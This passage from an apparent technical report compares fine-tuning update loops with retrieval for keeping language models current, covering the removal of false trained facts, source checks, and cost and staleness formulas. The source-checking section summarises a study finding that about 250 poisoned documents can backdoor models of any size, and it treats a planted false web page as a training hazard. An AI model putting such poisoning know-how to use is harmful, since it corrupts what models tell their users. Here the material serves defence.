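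Suppose an update loop found the page first. Its agent might write several pairs, such as "Which technology journalist is best at eating hot dogs?" with the answer "Thomas Germain". Once the model has trained on them, deleting the page does not change the weights, but the stored web address lets the developer find every pair that came from the page. The developer then has three main ways to remove the claim.

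The developer can overwrite the false answer by training the model on a corrected one. DPO could also make the false answer less likely. Overwriting is fairly easy when a true answer exists, such as the name of PayPal's new chief executive, but here the correction would have to be that no such championship took place. The false claim could also survive in other wordings or return after later training. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, the model often still gave sentences stating forgotten facts a far higher probability than it had before learning them.

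Unlearning tries to remove the claim without teaching a replacement. A simple version reverses the sign of the usual loss on the false pairs:

L(Θ) = −L_false(Θ) + λ L_keep(Θ)

Lowering this total makes the false answers less likely, while L_keep protects answers that should stay the same. But the first term can keep falling without limit as the probability of the false answers approaches zero, so training for too long can damage the model, especially its true answers that are similar to the false ones.

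Rolling back means returning to the checkpoint saved before the false page entered the training data. Of the three methods, only this one is certain to remove what the model learned from the page. In ALAS, it also discards later updates, because each round of training starts from the model that the previous round produced. If the page entered in round 3 and the developer discovers it after round 10, going back to round 2 discards eight rounds of updates. The developer can repeat them without the false pairs if the training data still exist. In a system like SEAL, where the model writes its own training data, the false claim might have affected later data too, so the developer would have to generate those again.

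Information is simpler to remove when it is stored in separate weights. Tang, Ni and colleagues' experiment used a set of LoRA matrices for each passage, so a developer could delete one passage's matrices and leave the others in place, which ALAS does not allow.

After any of these repairs, the developer should ask the model about the claim in several ways, including questions that only imply it, such as who won the championship. For RAG, the developer only needs to search the index for the claim and check that nothing comes back.

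### Checking sources before training

Checking sources before using them matters more for an update loop than for a search agent, because false facts are hard to remove from weights. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed did not grow with the amount of clean data, and the same pattern appeared in fine-tuning.

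That study shows that a large amount of good data does not necessarily dilute the effect of a little bad data. It tested backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. It did not measure how many false pages it takes to teach a model a false fact, so the figure of 250 does not apply directly. Update loops also train on small datasets. In ALAS's first Python round, one bad page that supplied all the pairs for a topic would have made up a tenth of the training data.

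Search tools find many machine-written pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) asked four AI search engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and ran the pages they cited through an AI-text detector. The detector labeled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey. Detectors make mistakes, and AI-generated pages are not necessarily wrong, but an update loop that uses them could train one model on another model's errors.

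Requiring several sources to agree would stop many false claims, but only if the sources are independent. Suppose each source has a probability e of containing a certain false claim, and there is a probability c that all k sources copied from the same original. The chance that they all contain the false claim is then

c × e + (1 − c) × eᵏ

If each source has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that three independent sources are all wrong is about 1 in 8,000. If there is a 20% chance that they share an original, it rises to about 1 in 100, and adding more copies hardly helps. An agent should therefore check where each page got its information, as well as counting pages. Atreja does not report whether asking ALAS's research agent for several sources made the training data more accurate.

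A rule requiring a second independent source would have rejected Germain's page, because nobody else could have reported on an invented championship. It would also reject some true facts. On the day Gridleaf 4 comes out, the release note may be the only source. The loop could keep such facts in a search index, where they are easy to correct, and train on them once other evidence appears.

Before training, the loop should also check each pair against the page it cites. ALAS does its research with OpenAI's Deep Research, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes a benchmark in which 78% of that service's citations were accurate. At that rate, about a fifth of the stored addresses would lead to pages that do not support the training answer. The check would remove many unsupported answers and make the training record more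 useful when a developer has to trace a mistake.

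## What updating and retrieving cost

The main costs of an update are research, source checks, writing the training data, training and testing. A developer pays these once per update, however many questions the model then answers. Hosting the custom model can add a continuing charge.

Most of the cost of RAG comes from answering questions, because building the index is cheap. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists its cheapest embedding model at $0.02 per million tokens, so indexing the 170,000 news articles in the RING study, at about 2,000 tokens each, would cost about $7.

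### The break-even point

Suppose an update costs U, an answer with retrieval costs r, and a closed-book answer costs p. For N questions, the update route costs U + pN and retrieval costs rN. Fine-tuning is cheaper when

N > U / (r − p)

N counts only the questions that arrive before the next update, when the developer pays U again. If U is $60, r is $0.012 and p is $0.004, each closed-book answer saves $0.008, and the break-even point is 7,500 questions. With monthly updates, that is 250 questions a day. If p is as high as r, fine-tuning never recovers its cost.

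The formula assumes that every question would otherwise need a search. If an agent runs a search for only one question in ten and answers the rest from memory, the average saving falls to a tenth, and the break-even point rises to 75,000 questions.

It also assumes that both routes are equally accurate. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives one more wrong answer per 100 questions, and each mistake costs $1 to correct. That adds $0.01 to p, which is more than the $0.008 saving. Small differences in accuracy can therefore matter more than any of the prices below.

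### Which models developers can still fine-tune

Retrieval works with almost any model, but far fewer models are available for fine-tuning. The training prices here are per million tokens, and the tokens are counted again for each pass through the data.

| Service | Models | Training price | Extra charge for using the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, existing customers only | $25 and $5 | 50% and 100% |
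| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash and older models, some open-weight models | $10 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.5 Flash | None through the global service, 50% elsewhere for some models |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku, Amazon Nova, Llama 3 models | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tinker | Open-weight models, from Qwen3-4B-class models to Kimi K3.1 Pro | $0.44 for Qwen3-8B, $32 for Kimi K3.1 Pro | No separate charge listed |

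OpenAI's training prices come from its *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026. Google's come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, which lists no Gemini 4 model for tuning. Google also lets developers train an already tuned model further, according to Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models*. A loop could use this to add each month's facts to the previous month's model, though repeated updates bring a risk of forgetting. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* gives an example of a step like ALAS's DPO, using Gemini 3.5 Flash.

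Outsiders seem unable to fine-tune Anthropic's recent models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024. When AWS introduced this option, its *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only managed service for fine-tuning Claude.

Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, has the strongest open-weight models, but a model tuned there may not stay available for long. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists 19 models retired on June 12, 2026 alone, for both training and use. A developer whose base model is retired may have to pay for another training run even if no facts have changed.

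### The calculation at current prices

Google offers Gemini 3.5 Flash both with and without tuning, which makes it a useful example. It costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens. If a question and its instructions take 200 tokens and the answer takes 300, including any reasoning, a closed-book answer costs $0.003.

Retrieving 4,000 tokens from the developer's own documents adds $0.006 for the longer prompt and $0.0025 for Google's retrieval service, which raises the cost of an answer from $0.003 to $0.0115. For web searches, Google Cloud charges $0.014 per query but nothing for the tokens in the results. An answer therefore costs $0.017 with one search and $0.073 with five.

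A small update might consist of two rounds like ALAS's, each with 10 topics and 100 question-answer pairs. If Google's research agent made 40 searches, read 300,000 tokens and wrote 20,000 for each topic, a round of research would cost $14. Training three times on 100 pairs of 100 tokens each would cost 30 cents. With testing, the two rounds come to about $30, in line with Atreja's estimate of tens of dollars per run. Almost all of this is research, so a cheaper training service would barely change the total. Paying a developer to spend an hour checking sources would probably raise it noticeably.

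Training a model can work as well as giving it the source text, but it can cost far more. SPA, the method with seven fixed prompts, needed 120 million tokens of synthetic text for 200 short passages. Generating that much text with Gemini 3.5 Flash at its half-price batch rate would cost $540, and one training pass over it would cost $1,200. The table shows how many questions it would take for each update to break even.

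| Retrieval method | Extra cost per question | $30 update | $1,740 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own documents | $0.0085 | 3,500 | 205,000 |
| One web search | $0.014 | 2,100 | 124,000 |
| Five web searches | $0.07 | 430 | 25,000 |

The larger update breaks even at 205,000 questions, or about 1,000 for each of the 200 passages, and few documents are asked about that often. A cheaper model hardly helps. With Qwen3-8B on Tinker, generating and training on the same amount of text would cost about $125, while 4,000 extra prompt tokens would cost $0.00078 per question. Even with a free search index, the break-even point would be 160,000 questions.

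Google's first 5,000 searches each month are free, which also favors retrieval for low-volume users. With one search per question and monthly updates, a $30 update would break even at about 7,100 questions instead of 2,100.

The low break-even point in the last row favors fine-tuning only if the model can answer without searching. Questions that need five searches often require combining several facts, which the LoRA model in *RAG or Learning?* could rarely do.

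Outside Google's global service, a surcharge makes a tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash cost 50% more per token than the untuned version. The surcharge applies to the whole answer, so the saving over retrieval shrinks as answers get longer. Above about 1,800 output tokens, including reasoning, the tuned model costs more than retrieval from the developer's own documents, however many questions it answers.

Hosting costs matter most when the developer runs the model. If a dedicated chip costs $2 an hour, for example, it costs $1,440 a month whether or not anyone asks a question. Fine-tuning adds this cost only if the developer would otherwise have used a shared model that charges by the token. A developer who already hosts an open-weight model may pay nothing extra for hosting after replacing it with a tuned version.

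### Prompt caching and falling prices

Prompt caching lets a service process text once and reuse the result for other prompts that begin with the same text. Ordinary RAG benefits only slightly, because the retrieved passages change with each question and only the fixed instructions stay the same. But if there are few new facts, a developer can put all of them at the start of every prompt so that they can be cached.

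The 100 pairs from one ALAS round would take about 10,000 tokens. Adding them to a Gemini 3.5 Flash prompt costs $0.015 without caching. With caching, they cost a tenth as much per prompt, plus $0.01 an hour for storage. At 100 questions an hour, that comes to $0.0016 per question, so a $30 update breaks even after about 19,000 questions instead of 2,000.

That comparison applies to a developer who already has the text, such as a library's own release notes. If the developer needs the loop's research to produce the pairs, the research costs the same for fine-tuning and retrieval. Fine-tuning then adds only the cost of training and testing, perhaps $1.60, and breaks even after about 1,000 questions.

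OpenAI's discount is even larger for some models. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it charges $2.00 per million ordinary input tokens, $2.50 to store them in a 30-minute cache and $0.10 to reuse them. A cache like this works best with steady traffic, because the developer has to pay the storage price again after a quiet period.

Falling model prices also favor retrieval. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens, according to its developer forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less*. GPT-6 Luna now costs $0.10. At these three prices, 4,000 tokens of retrieved text cost $0.004, $0.0008 and $0.0004. If the search index is free, a $30 update breaks even only after it has replaced retrieval for 7,500, 37,500 and 75,000 questions, respectively. Cheaper models can also lower the cost of updates, but they do not lower search fees or the cost of human checking.

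### The cost of being out of date

Between updates, a fine-tuned model gives old answers about anything that has changed. Suppose a fact changes at random at an average rate of λ times a day. The chance that it has changed at least once t days after an update is 1 − e^(−λt). If updates come every T days and questions arrive evenly, the average chance is

S = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

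For a fact that changes every 90 days on average, λ is 1/90. With an update every 30 days, S is about 15%. The table gives other combinations.

| Average time between changes | Update every 7 days | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 37% | 77% | 92% |
| 90 days | 4% | 15% | 37% |
| 365 days | 1% | 4% | 11% |

When updates are much more frequent than changes, S is close to λT/2, so halving the interval roughly halves the share of outdated answers.

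Some changes are predictable. If Gridleaf announces its release dates, a developer can run the loop on the day version 4 comes out, and S for Gridleaf's default settings could be close to zero. The formula assumes that changes are random, so it works better for facts such as a company's chief executive or a newly discovered software flaw. It also assumes that each update succeeds, so the real share of wrong answers will be higher.

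More frequent updates reduce mistakes but cost more. If q questions arrive each day and an outdated answer costs w, the daily cost of updates and outdated answers together is approximately

U/T + q × w × λT/2

which is lowest when

T = √[2U / (q × w × λ)]

If the same $60 update serves 500 questions a day, each outdated answer costs 10 cents and a change occurs every 90 days, the best update interval is about 15 days. Updates and outdated answers then cost a combined $8.16 a day. Retrieval is cheaper here, adding $4 a day at $0.008 per question, even though the roughly 7,350 questions per update almost reach the original break-even point.

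In general, if the developer updates at the best interval, fine-tuning is cheaper than retrieval when there are more than 2U / (r − p) questions per update. That is 15,000 in this example, twice the original number. The number doubles regardless of how often facts change or how much an outdated answer costs, though both affect how often the developer should update.

This calculation favors retrieval by assuming that it is always current. An index is out of date until someone adds the new page, and GPT-5.6 Luna still named PayPal's former chief executive as the current one after searching. But adding a page to an index costs a fraction of a cent, so a developer can afford to update the index much more often than retrain the model.

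### Measured costs of memorizing and retrieving text

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of text between a model's original training and a searchable store. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They gave the models stores of different sizes and tested them on nine sets of questions, with five retrieved passages per question.

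They fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × n^(−δ) × s^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

L measures how poorly a model predicts the right answer. P is the value of L without retrieval, which depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. The rest of the formula is the benefit of retrieving from a store of R billion tokens, where n is the number of parameters in billions and s is the number of training tokens per parameter, divided by 10. If δ and ζ are positive, as they were on seven of the nine question sets, small and lightly trained models benefit most.

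The logarithm reflects how quickly the benefit of a larger store levels off. In the median case, a store with one token per model parameter gave 91% of the largest gain that Singh and colleagues observed. Once a model had trained on about five tokens per parameter, each token in the store replaced more than one token of further training. Commercial models train on far more text than that, so by this measure another token usually helps them more in a store than in training. The number of training tokens that one stored token replaced varied by benchmark, averaging about five on Natural Questions and 678 on CommonsenseQA.

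When the researchers measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions instead of L, the main result reversed, and larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval.

These exchange rates are in tokens, not money, but an appendix gives estimates of the computing involved. Training takes about 6 calculations per parameter for each token. Embedding takes about 2, but the embedding model had 8 billion parameters, so adding a token to the store took more computing than training a 1-billion-parameter model on it. Training and embedding take equal computing when the trained model has about 2.7 billion parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model, training on a token would take about 26 times as much computing as embedding it.

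For the 1-billion-parameter model, embedding each question and reading five passages added about 12 trillion calculations. This extra work would equal the computing used in the model's largest training run after roughly 49 million questions.

The study is only indirect evidence about updates, because it used original training rather than fine-tuning on synthetic text, and its questions were not about events after a cutoff. For the larger models, 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieval remained when the store contained only text that the model had already trained on, so retrieval mostly helped these models use familiar text. A fact from after the cutoff is missing from the weights, so the value of a store that contains it could be quite different.

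### Uses that favor each route on cost alone

Which method costs less depends mostly on how many questions arrive about each fact before it changes. At SPA's scale, training on one passage with Gemini 3.5 Flash costs about $8.70, while retrieval from the developer's own documents adds less than a cent per question. Training could quickly recover its cost in a support assistant that gives thousands of short answers a day about the same few settings. It would never do so for a law firm's archive where most documents come up once or twice a year.

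Fine-tuning also suits developers who already host a model, and uses where delays matter, since RING's 8B model began responding in about a tenth of the time that RAG with reranking took. Retrieval is cheaper when the collection is large, when traffic is irregular, or when the information is prices or schedules that change within days. It is also cheaper for long answers from any service that charges more for tuned models.

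A single product can receive both kinds of question. A developer could log which documents users need, train the model on the few that come up constantly, and leave the rest in the index. The saving would depend on the model skipping searches it doesn't need, because if it searches every time, the developer pays for both training and retrieval.
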